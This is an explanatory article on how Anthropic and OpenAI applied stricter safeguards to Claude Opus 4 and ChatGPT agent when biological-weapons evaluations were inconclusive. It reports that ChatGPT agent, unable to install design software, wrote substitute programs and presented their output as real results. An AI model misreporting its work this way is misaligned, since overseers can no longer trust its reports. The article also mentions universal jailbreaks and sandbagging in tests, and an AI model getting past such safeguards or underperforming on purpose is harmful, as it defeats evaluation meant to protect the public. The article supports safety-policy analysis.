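# Precautionary safeguard levels for AI models whose capability evaluations are inconclusive

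## Capability thresholds, safeguard levels and what "cannot rule out" means

A precautionary safeguard level is a set of protections that an AI developer applies to a model without having established that the model is dangerous enough to need them. The practice grew out of the safety policies that developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, have published since 2023. In such a policy, a company names abilities it considers dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and promises stricter protections for any model that has them. Since May 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, have released several models with the stricter protections as a precaution, because they could not determine from their tests whether the models had such abilities.

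Defenders of the practice regard it as conditional approval, which permits use within stated limits before an assessment is complete but still requires the remaining work to be done. Some critics say the companies release models too early, while others say they restrict users without proof of danger. Much of the dispute depends on terms the companies defined themselves, and small differences in wording determine what a company must do.

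### Frameworks, thresholds and safeguards

A frontier safety framework is a public document in which a developer sets out how it will test its models for catastrophic abilities and respond to the results. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, drawing on a proposal from METR, a non-profit AI safety organisation. Two texts governed the decisions of mid-2025: version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in effect from 14 May, and version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April. Both are company policies that the companies can rewrite.

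Each text ties capability thresholds to safeguard levels. A capability threshold is a predefined level of dangerous ability that triggers stricter safeguards. A safeguard level is the set of measures the company must then apply. Anthropic calls its levels AI Safety Level Standards. ASL-2 was the baseline for all its models until May 2025, and ASL-3 is the next level up. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a summary for the public, defines High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could introduce unprecedented new pathways. "Severe harm" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Models with High capability need sufficient safeguards before release, and those with Critical capability also need them during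 development.

Deployment measures, one of two kinds of safeguard, guard against misuse by people who reach the model through the company's service. Under ASL-2, Anthropic trains its models to refuse harmful requests and searches for abuse automatically. Under ASL-3, it must make the system robust to persistent attempts at misuse, for instance with classifiers, which are separate AI models that monitor conversations and block dangerous passages. The main concern is the universal jailbreak, a prompting strategy that reliably gets past a model's protections across many harmful requests.

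Security measures guard against theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that hold what it has learned. A thief who has the weights can run the model on other machines, without the developer's classifiers and monitoring. ASL-3 security is meant to protect against criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It is not meant to protect against state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, or insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights.

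Not every threshold requires both security and deployment safeguards. Anthropic's threshold for a model that could replace an entry-level researcher requires ASL-3 security but not ASL-3 deployment measures, and OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement also requires only security controls. For biological weapons, both companies require both kinds of safeguard. The companies differ in how firmly they commit to specific measures. Anthropic lists seven criteria that it must satisfy for ASL-3 deployment, including red-teaming (attacks by testers hired to break the protections) and rapid repair of any breach. OpenAI lists security practices that it will require for High models, but it offers its list of protections against misuse only as examples.

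### How the two biological-weapons thresholds read

Anthropic calls its threshold CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" (such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering) in "obtaining, producing, or deploying CBRN weapons". Anthropic compares what such people could achieve with full access to the model and with only the online resources available in 2023, assuming they have funding and up to a year but start without specialist expertise.

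A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors, defined as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", and so "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". The assistance is judged against what these actors could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

The definitions describe much the same danger, an amateur who succeeds because of the model. They rely on the words "significantly" and "meaningful" rather than numbers, and Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that it is uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It keeps a confidential list of the particular abilities that would lead it to strengthen protections. Its policy is also inconsistent, since the summary table refers to attackers who "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, but the detailed definition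 uses "or", so help with a single stage could be enough to meet it. A developer deciding whether a model has crossed such a threshold is therefore uncertain about both what the model can do and where the threshold lies.

### Uplift and proxy evaluations

Both definitions measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model than without it. If a novice succeeds with probability *p*₁ when using the model and *p*₀ when using only the baseline tools, the uplift is *p*₁ − *p*₀. A model can know a great deal of virology and provide no uplift if a patient reader could have found the same material in 2021, while a model with patchier knowledge can provide a lot if it helps at the one step where amateurs usually fail. The baseline is fixed in a past year because, if each new model were compared with the last one, many small steps could add up to a large danger without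 any single model crossing the threshold. A fixed baseline also makes the comparison awkward to carry out, as Anthropic acknowledges in its policy.

Developers can't measure uplift on the real task, because that would mean asking novices to build a weapon, so they use proxy evaluations, which test skills thought necessary for the dangerous act. OpenAI tests whether a model can supply critical and sensitive information, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work, at each of five stages of making a biological threat, which it calls ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Most such tests are automated, and OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each, a preset score signalling that the model may have reached the capability threshold. Slower and more expensive studies, which OpenAI calls deep dives, can follow. These may be expert red-teaming, outside assessments,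 or wet-laboratory experiments, in which people handle real biological materials.

A proxy can show that a model is below a threshold, but not that the model has reached it. Suppose a novice could make the weapon with a model's help only if the model had a certain skill. A model that truly lacks the skill is then below the threshold, but a model that has it may be on either side, because making a weapon takes other things as well. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to meet new laws in California and the European Union, states that some evaluations can help rule a threshold out, but that passing them does not establish that the model has reached it. A failed test clears a model only for now. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on ability, since users may later find better prompts or connect the model to better tools.

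As models improve and pass more proxies, the developer can no longer rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, but still cannot prove that it has. In practice, the closer a model comes to a threshold, the longer Anthropic needs to determine its status, according to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

### Three findings and three responses

After an assessment, the developer can conclude that the model is below the threshold, that it is above, or that the evidence supports neither conclusion. Whatever the finding, the developer can release the model under its existing safeguards, release it under the stricter ones, or hold it back.

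| Finding | Release under the old level | Release under the stricter level | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | The ordinary case | More protection than the framework requires | Nothing in the framework calls for it |
| Undetermined | Treats missing proof of danger as clearance | Precautionary activation | Waits for better evidence |
| Above the threshold | Breaks the framework | What the framework requires | Required until the safeguards are ready |

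Precautionary activation, the middle cell, means applying the stricter safeguard level when the developer has neither shown that a model crosses the capability threshold nor ruled it out. The adjacent cells in the same row are the realistic alternatives, and critics of the practice would prefer one of them. The stricter level burdens users needlessly if the model is below the threshold, and if the model is above it, the outcome depends on whether the safeguards are as good as the framework assumes.

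When Anthropic finds that a model needs ASL-3 safeguards but cannot yet provide them, its 2025 policy allows interim measures that give the same level of assurance, such as blocking answers or switching to a weaker model for one subject. If these measures fail, the company must withdraw the model or, where the problem is security, delete the weights.

The grid applies to one threshold at a time, and a framework usually has another one higher up. Anthropic's policy therefore allows release under ASL-3 only if a follow-up assessment confirms that the model does not need ASL-4. For biology the next threshold is CBRN-4, substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme. When a model is released under ASL-3 as a precaution, the finding is undetermined for CBRN-3 and below the threshold for CBRN-4, and the soundness of the release depends on the CBRN-4 finding. OpenAI's framework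 of April 2025 contains no safeguards for a Critical model, only a commitment to halt further development until OpenAI has specified some, so the company has no stricter level ready to activate if it cannot rule out Critical.

### "Has reached", "is treated as having reached", "cannot be ruled out"

Company announcements and press reports use three phrases almost interchangeably, though they describe different things. "The model has reached the threshold" describes the model, and is true or false regardless of what anyone knows. "We cannot rule out that it has" describes the evidence. "We are treating it as having reached the threshold" describes what the company does, without committing it to any view about the model.

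OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reported that, after new evaluations and expert assessments, the company "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, then an unreleased model. This was a statement about the evidence, and at the time it was compatible with Astra being either above or below the Critical threshold.

It was also compatible with a wide range of opinion inside the company. A developer that puts the chance at one in twenty and a developer that puts it at nineteen in twenty can both honestly write "cannot rule out", because neither framework fixes the confidence at which a threshold counts as ruled out. Anthropic comes closer to a standard. To keep a model under ASL-2 it has to show that the model is unlikely to reach any threshold, barring surprising advances in techniques that a moderately resourced group could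 apply after training. The showing has four parts:

- a map of the likely ways in which attackers could use the model, with a case that no serious one is missing;
- tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills;
- a demonstration that researchers with an attacker's resources cannot draw useful results from it, working on a version without safety training;
- a forecast of how far scores might rise before the next full round of tests.

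This standard requires the company to show that a model is well below the threshold. A model just under CBRN-3 may well fail it, and so may a model the company knows too little about. Anthropic foresaw the second situation. A footnote in the policy mentions a possibly substantial period in which models are not demonstrably close to the threshold but the company still cannot rule out the risk to its satisfaction. A statement that the company "cannot rule out" a capability should therefore not be read as saying that the model probably has it.

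A company that "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold must treat it as having crossed only if the company has a rule requiring this. In mid-2025, only one of the two companies had written such a rule.

### The undetermined case under the rules of mid-2025

If Anthropic could not make the showing described above, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", upgrade to ASL-3 and check that ASL-4 was unnecessary. The policy likewise permitted release if the model was sufficiently far from the thresholds, or if the ASL-3 safeguards were in place and the higher thresholds had been excluded. Treating such a model as having surpassed the threshold removes the left-hand cell of the undetermined row in the table above.

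When Anthropic announced the release of Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, it described that rule in two ways. In the background section, it wrote that the higher standard is also required when the company has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. A few paragraphs later, it called the decision proactive and consistent with a policy that "allows us to err on the side of caution".

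If the policy required the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic could not have released the model under ASL-2, and a gap in those safeguards would be a breach of the policy. If the policy only permitted them, Anthropic was giving users and the public extra protection that it could reduce or withdraw as it saw fit. The test for returning to ASL-2 also differs. According to the announcement, Anthropic may remove or adjust the protections if it concludes that the model "has not surpassed" the threshold. The policy requires the model to be sufficiently far below the threshold, so a model just under it would pass the announcement's test but fail the policy's.

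The stricter reading, that the policy required Anthropic to apply the ASL-3 safeguards, seems better than the softer one, that Anthropic applied them voluntarily. In its report on the ASL-3 measures, Anthropic stated that it "could not rule out the need" for them. That comes very close to the condition in the policy, and once the condition was met, Anthropic's earlier good intentions did not change its obligation. The softer reading does have some support. The duty arises only once the company finds that it cannot make the showing, so a company that acts earlier acts voluntarily. After its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had decided to prepare ASL-3 for its next most advanced model whether or not it had by then determined a need, partly for practice. The footnote quoted above also uses the word "choose" for Anthropic's decision to implement the safeguards.

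OpenAI's framework has no equivalent sentence. The company's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own senior staff, reviews the test results and can determine that the model has crossed the threshold, determine that it has not, or recommend deep-dive research if it needs more evidence. The framework has no provision for a deep dive that is also inconclusive. The group makes a holistic judgment on all the evidence, so a score above an indicative threshold does not settle the finding.

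Two other passages add some caution but do not close the gap. If a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, OpenAI will start work on the safeguards before any formal finding, but this commitment does not cover release. If a model may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests), OpenAI can choose to assume a conservative upper bound on its capabilities.

OpenAI was therefore using its discretion when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology later in 2025. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of 2026 says, as an example of a safety margin, that OpenAI has "out of an abundance of caution" treated models as crossing a threshold that it could not rule out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. The passage describes past practice and does not commit OpenAI to repeating it. The blog ailabwatch had made a related complaint in April 2025, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness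 Framework*, that the sections on safeguards state no level of assurance and so commit OpenAI to little.

### Who decides

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who carries out the policy, decide whether the company has ruled out that a model has reached a capability threshold and whether its safeguards meet the standard. Before going ahead, they share the decision and the reports behind it with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. The policy gives neither body a vote on individual releases. Anthropic also commits to notify the US government when a model needs stronger safeguards than ASL-2, and to commission a yearly outside review, which covers whether the company followed its procedures but not whether its decisions were right.

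At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and OpenAI Leadership, which is the chief executive or a designee, makes the decisions. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision and require reports on it, and the board can reverse it. Anthropic's text does not explicitly give its own board the power to reverse decisions.

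Neither framework requires anyone outside the company to consent to a release. Both also let the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, provided the company says so publicly. This arrangement matters more when evaluations are inconclusive, because the evidence constrains the decision less and more depends on the judgment of a few executives.

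Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and the latest version listed in Anthropic (2026) is 3.3, in effect from 26 May 2026. OpenAI's published text still appears to be the April 2025 version, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach when it introduced the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version is under way.

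## Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent: the first two decisions

Anthropic applied a stricter safeguard level as a precaution for the first time in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. OpenAI did the same in July with ChatGPT agent. Both companies were mainly worried that their models might help an amateur make a known biological weapon. Most of the public evidence comes from the system cards, the safety testing reports that developers publish when they release a model.

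### Why Anthropic prepared ASL-3 early

Anthropic released its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under ASL-2 because it judged the model sufficiently far below the CBRN-3 threshold. The test results still gave some cause for concern, since the model had improved in every area and people who used it in trials on proxy weapons tasks gained some uplift. Anthropic warned at the time that coming models might cross the threshold. After the launch, it decided to prepare ASL-3 protections for the next model in any case. It wanted them ready before its policy required them, and it expected to need several rounds of revision to get them right.

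An inconclusive finding on Opus 4 therefore did not have to delay the launch. Anthropic still needed the evaluations to rule out the need for ASL-4. It also needed them for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model due for release the same day, which could stay under ASL-2 only if Anthropic ruled out CBRN-3 for it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models sorts the company's tests into two kinds. A rule-out evaluation, like the proxies described earlier, can show only that a model is below a threshold. A rule-in evaluation is meant to show that a model has crossed it. Rule-in evaluations set a higher bar and usually require a trial with human participants, which makes them much harder to run. Anthropic gave priority to rule-out evaluations, so its programme was less suited to showing that a model had crossed a threshold.

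Anthropic tested many snapshots, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Some were "helpful-only" versions, without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's internal Frontier Red Team compiled all the snapshots' scores into a report on the models' capabilities, and another team criticised the report before the final decision.

### The bioweapons-acquisition trial

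The most direct evidence on uplift came from a controlled trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic recruited the participants through two contracting firms, and specialists at Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric covering the key steps.

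The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic measured uplift as the average score with the model divided by the average score without it, rather than as the difference in success rates, *p*₁ − *p*₀, described earlier. This ratio was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the previous round of testing, it was 1.53 on Deloitte's updated rubric.

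Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that a ratio of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the 2.8 cut-off to rule out CBRN-3.

The numbers support that caution. Opus 4's ratio would have reached 2.8 if the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, or if the group with the model had averaged 70% instead of 63%. Anthropic reports a margin of 13 percentage points on each group's average, and with so few people in a group, one or two unusual participants can move the average by several points. Sonnet 4's ratio of 1.70 was further from 2.8, and would have reached it only if the control group had averaged 15% or the group with the model 70%. But the trial used an early snapshot of Sonnet 4, which Anthropic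 thought was probably less capable than the released model, so 1.70 may be too low.

No model could have reached the upper cut-off. The control group averaged 25%, so the ratio would have been only 4 even if every participant in the other group had written a perfect plan. If "raw uplift" means the difference between the two averages, it could not have exceeded 0.75. The trial could therefore help to clear a model but could not have confirmed that one was dangerous.

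All participants, with or without Claude, also made errors that the graders classed as critical. The trial tested planning on paper, without laboratory work or the need to obtain materials. Anthropic calls such trials substantially weaker proxies for real attacks, but says it adopted a similar cut-off anyway to be conservative. It was unsure how uplift in a test translates to the real world, and its best estimates came from a probabilistic model. It was also unsure how much hands-on skill matters compared with theoretical knowledge, since some of the experts it surveyed thought others overstated how much a lack of hands-on skill would hold an attacker back.

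Trials of this kind were rare in mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared seven AI developers in *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) and credited Anthropic with one trial and the other six companies with none. The comparison does not count a study of novices, described below, that OpenAI published the same month.

### The virology tasks and the expert testers

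In another set of tests, the model worked alone. Anthropic and three outside organisations, SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, built two long tasks in which an AI agent had to work through the process of acquiring a virus. Each task had a design component and required the agent to write laboratory protocols, and the agent succeeded only if it got every subtask right. A score below 50% would count towards ruling the model out, a score above 80% would count towards ruling it in, and anything in between would require more evaluation.

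Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other, counting the best of five attempts on each, so it passed the rule-in mark on one of the two. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, which put it in the middle zone on both. Most of the improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the newer models came from the design component of the tasks rather than the laboratory protocols.

Deloitte's biosecurity staff also spent three days in long conversations with helpful-only and standard versions of the models to see how far they could assist an attacker. The exercise had no numerical cut-off, so Anthropic asked the experts whether releasing each model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harm. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process of acquiring a weapon, while Sonnet 4 had improved in places but not enough to increase harm. Both models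 still made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried.

The remaining biology tests pointed in different directions:

| Test | Anthropic's cut-off | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition trial | Acceptable up to 2.8×; significant risk from 5× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
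| Virology task 1 | Out below 50%; in above 80% | 55% | 83% |
| Virology task 2 | Out below 50%; in above 80% | 63.5% | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | One complete, workable design | Not reached | Not reached |
| LAB-Bench, four sets of biology questions | Human level on all four | Close to human level on three | Human level on three, well below on the fourth |

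Some of these results were not very informative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had already cleared, had also beaten the experts on the virology questions with images, so a high score there could no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one. The two new models scored slightly below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 18 on the bioweapons knowledge questions, but Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable.

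### Why Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 but not Opus 4

Anthropic's numerical cut-offs alone do not explain why Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 ended up at different levels. Both were below 2.8 in the acquisition trial. Neither scored below 50% on a virology task, so under the company's zones Sonnet 4 needed additional evaluation. The company wrote that Sonnet 4 "remains below our rule-in threshold" on those tasks, which is true, but a model has to score below the rule-out threshold to be cleared.

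Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 differed in their overall pattern of results. On the acquisition trial, Sonnet 4 performed close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and well short of Opus 4. Deloitte's experts also found it similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly weaker than Opus 4. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 had "not improved enough in the relevant capabilities" to require ASL-3. This reasoning depends on the earlier finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was safely below the threshold, since even a small improvement on a model near the threshold could have crossed it. Anthropic planned further analysis and testing of Sonnet 4 but did not expect the result to change.

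Opus 4's trial result was near the cut-off, one virology score was above the rule-in mark, and the experts reported a substantial increase in risk. The critical errors, the middling knowledge score and the failure to complete the DNA-screening task were evidence against its having crossed CBRN-3. Anthropic described the model's performance on dangerous weapons-related knowledge as mixed, and found that it could neither say that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold nor clearly rule this out.

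### ASL-4 and the questions left open

Anthropic was much more confident that Opus 4 fell below CBRN-4, the threshold for help to state weapons programmes. The model did about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet on short computational biology tasks and on questions about unusual biological engineering, and could not complete the tasks consistently even with specialised tools. Expert testers thought it was still unlikely to give specialists substantial help with new kinds of weapon. Anthropic therefore placed the model far from the ASL-4 threshold.

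Anthropic pointed out some weaknesses in the finding. Its work on the ASL-4 danger was still preliminary. The biological engineering questions had no clear pass mark, and SecureBio, which wrote them, expected human experts to score only about 10%, which models had apparently already exceeded. Anthropic therefore did not treat that test as strong evidence for ruling out ASL-4 and relied more on the other results.

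All of this evidence concerns biology, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. For chemistry, Anthropic ran no tests of its own and drew on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. For nuclear and radiological weapons, it relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shares only high-level results with Anthropic. Anthropic does not publish those results.

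Anthropic described the release under ASL-3 as "precautionary" and "provisional". It was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed the stricter level, and a return to ASL-2 remained possible. The company gave no date for finishing that work. In the meantime, it turned on classifiers aimed at biological weapons and put more than 100 security controls in place.

Outsiders could check only part of this reasoning. Anthropic withholds some thresholds and results because they are sensitive, although it shares its full assessment with outside testers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares model reports with STREAM, a list of details that reports on chemical and biological tests should include. For its best-documented test, the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23 criteria at least in part. OpenAI's report on its o3 model did about as well, with 11 of 20 for a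 test on laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of questions on biological threats.

### ChatGPT agent: a small step from o3

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and operate a virtual computer for a user. Its model is in the same family as o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released in April without classing it as High in biology.

The company had been expecting to reach the threshold for some time. It had already written that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In June it announced more safety testing and warned that its models might soon be able to give such help, as Nolan recalled in a Fortune report on the launch, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (2025).

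OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it would treat the launch as High in biology and chemistry, though it acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The Safety Advisory Group had recommended this treatment, and OpenAI activated the associated safeguards.

Four of the tests were sets of questions with written or multiple-choice answers. OpenAI compared the model with o3 and, on three of them, with human experts:

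| Test | Human baseline | ChatGPT agent | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on the five stages of making a biological threat | None | Above 20% at every stage | o3 with browsing was also above 20% at every stage |
| 350 virology questions on troubleshooting, with images | 40% (average expert) | Above the baseline | No higher than o3 |
| 108 open-ended questions on faulty laboratory protocols | 54% (expert consensus); 42% (median expert) | Below both baselines, but the best of the models | Higher than o3 |
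| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge | 80% (expert consensus); 63% (80th-percentile expert) | Between the two baselines | o3 was also between the two |

Tacit knowledge here means what people learn by doing the work or from someone who has. OpenAI commissioned questions to test for it and never published them. Every model in the comparison beat the 80th-percentile expert on these questions. Every model, including the older and weaker GPT-4o, also beat the average expert score on the virology questions. These results do little to show that ChatGPT agent had crossed a threshold that o3 had not.

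A small change in method can reverse the result of such comparisons. OpenAI had earlier reported that a version of o3 with browsing scored 43% on the protocol questions, just above the median expert. It later took further steps against contamination, which occurs when a model finds the answers online instead of working them out, and o3's score fell below the median expert's.

### What outside experts found

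SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that had also worked on Anthropic's tests, had eight people try a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent. They judged it about as capable as o3 on tasks that mainly require knowledge or reasoning, and better on tasks that benefit from finding and combining many sources. They thought this ability gave it some qualitatively new capabilities that would be particularly useful to an attacker.

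The clearest numerical gap came from ten very hard biology questions that required a thorough literature search. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the result indicates how much o3 could gain from better search, but it is weak evidence of how the two models compare overall. On 25 virology questions, ChatGPT agent succeeded and failed on the same questions as o3. It did worse than o3 on two other sets of questions, apparently because OpenAI had changed the product during testing and the model had begun to answer after only a few seconds of reasoning.

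Results were again uneven on tasks that required tools. The model got a nearly perfect score on a DNA design task and partly succeeded at a task on evading a safeguard against acquiring pathogens, avoiding an error that earlier models had usually made. When it failed to install a piece of biological design software, it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as results from the real software. Two virologists who spent about ten hours with the model found it better than earlier ones at locating obscure publications and able to handle several parts of a complicated request at once.

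OpenAI also asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. It answered knowledge questions nearly as well as a specialist but was less reliable at carrying out tasks. The experts saw substantial potential for uplift, particularly for graduate students and for researchers moving from other fields who already had laboratory experience.

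That finding does not settle whether the model meets the High threshold, which concerns novices. The experts thought an inexperienced user, such as an undergraduate with some biology, would still need practical skill and judgement. The model gave wrong details that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months of work and thousands of dollars. But the experts also thought a resourceful novice who kept trying could become a real threat. OpenAI defines "novice" so broadly that it is hard to say exactly which of these users the term covers.

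A separate group of experts from Signature Science assessed whether the model could help design a new biological threat, which is relevant to the higher Critical threshold. They found that it could summarise the published literature effectively but did not add significantly to existing resources, and they rated none of its responses as Critical.

### The study of novices

OpenAI also tested novices directly. After a trial run with experienced testers who had no background in biosafety, a contractor recruited people with training in science or engineering subjects other than biology. Participants spent at least a day getting used to ChatGPT agent and then took two one-hour quizzes, one with search engines but no language model and the other with both search engines and ChatGPT agent. Each quiz had 10 to 15 long-answer questions about making either anthrax or the toxin abrin.

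| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it defined as a Cohen's *d* of 0.6. This means that two averages differ by 0.6 standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. OpenAI tested whether the true effect was larger than 0.6 and found no support for this on either quiz (*p* = 0.95 for abrin and *p* = 0.99 for anthrax). Values this high mean that the scores were well below what an effect of 0.6 would normally produce, which is evidence against a large benefit but does not rule out a smaller one. The published averages and margins imply an effect of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation for abrin and almost none for anthrax.

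The study has a more basic limitation as evidence about the High threshold, which concerns what the model could do without safeguards. Participants used an early version of the product with its safety training and some of its protections in place, so OpenAI reported the study among its tests of the safeguards. It later cited the study as evidence that users would have trouble extracting dangerous information bit by bit. A null result could mean that the underlying model was of little use to novices, or that the safeguards prevented it from helping them. Anthropic had avoided this ambiguity by removing the safeguards in its own trial.

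### Why OpenAI classed the model differently from o3

OpenAI argued that its earlier models were already close to High and that ChatGPT agent was a little better, though it did not claim a large jump. Each recent improvement looked minor by itself, but OpenAI believed that such steps could together carry a model across the threshold. The fixed baseline in OpenAI's framework guards against the same problem.

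ChatGPT agent also performed about as well as o3 on the hacking tests, but OpenAI found this reassuring because it did not consider its earlier models close to the High threshold in cybersecurity. It concluded that the agent was below High in that field. A similar result was a reason for concern in biology, where OpenAI had already called its models borderline.

SecureBio's findings give another reason for treating ChatGPT agent differently from o3, since the ability to search, combine sources and handle long requests could matter more to an attacker than a slightly higher quiz score. But the published evidence does not explain why OpenAI placed o3 below the threshold. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, a critical review of developers' testing, noted that o3 matched or substantially outperformed the expert baselines on most of its biology tests, and that OpenAI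 had not explained how it concluded that these results fell short of dangerous capability. If the evidence on ChatGPT agent was inconclusive, the evidence on o3 may have been too.

OpenAI staff described the decision in slightly different ways. Boaz Barak, a member of its technical staff, wrote that the risk was "very real" but that the company could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to create severe biological harm. In a post reproduced in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, a commentary on the launch, OpenAI safety researcher Keren Gu wrote that the company classes a model as High if it could significantly lower the barriers to biological misuse "even if risk isn't certain". Her wording makes uncertainty part of the classification, whereas the framework defines High by what a model can do. In the system card, OpenAI said it was treating the launch as High. Nolan reported the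 classification as meaning that the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI had made.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did not announce further tests to determine whether its model had crossed the threshold, or say it might relax the safeguards if the model had not.

| | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | ChatGPT agent (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in doubt | CBRN-3: significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds | High in biology and chemistry: meaningful help to novices with known threats |
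| Evidence that the model had crossed it | 2.53× uplift, close to the 2.8× cut-off; 83% on one virology task; experts saw substantially increased risk in parts of the process | Better than most experts on tacit knowledge; better than o3 at research across many sources; experts saw substantial potential for uplift |
| Evidence that it had not | Critical errors in every plan; 17 of 33 on weapons knowledge; no complete design that evaded DNA screening | Below the median expert on protocols; costly errors in its advice; no large effect on novices, though with safeguards on |
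| Work left open | Further evaluation of CBRN-3, with a possible return to ASL-2 | No further test of the threshold announced |
| Safeguards switched on | ASL-3: classifiers against biological-weapons misuse, monitoring, a bug bounty and stronger protection of the weights | High: training to refuse, two layers of automated monitoring, account bans, a bug bounty and security controls |

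## The case that this is sound conditional approval

Defenders of the two releases accept that the companies did not know whether their models had crossed the threshold, but argue that they handled this uncertainty well. Stricter safeguards inconvenience users only slightly, a missed danger could kill thousands of people, and waiting for a clear test result could take a long time and still produce no answer. On this view, Anthropic and OpenAI did roughly what a medicines regulator does when it lets doctors prescribe a promising drug while the manufacturer finishes the trials.

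### What the defenders say

Anthropic's main defence is preparation. Its announcement said that it could refine the protections "before we needed them". It also expected daily operation to reveal problems that nobody had foreseen. In its report on the measures, Anthropic admitted that the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect" and hoped to find and fix the faults quickly. A fault in a classifier does less damage if it is found while the model behind it may well be harmless than if it is found after a model has proved dangerous.

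Anthropic did some of this learning before the launch. Through the company HackerOne, it offered outside security researchers rewards for universal jailbreaks that could defeat the new classifiers. The classifiers were then guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that did not need them. The rewards programme and other red-teaming found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic reports that it found fixes for them. If it had waited for proof of danger before building the classifiers, it would have had to find these weaknesses either while delaying the launch or with a dangerous model already in use.

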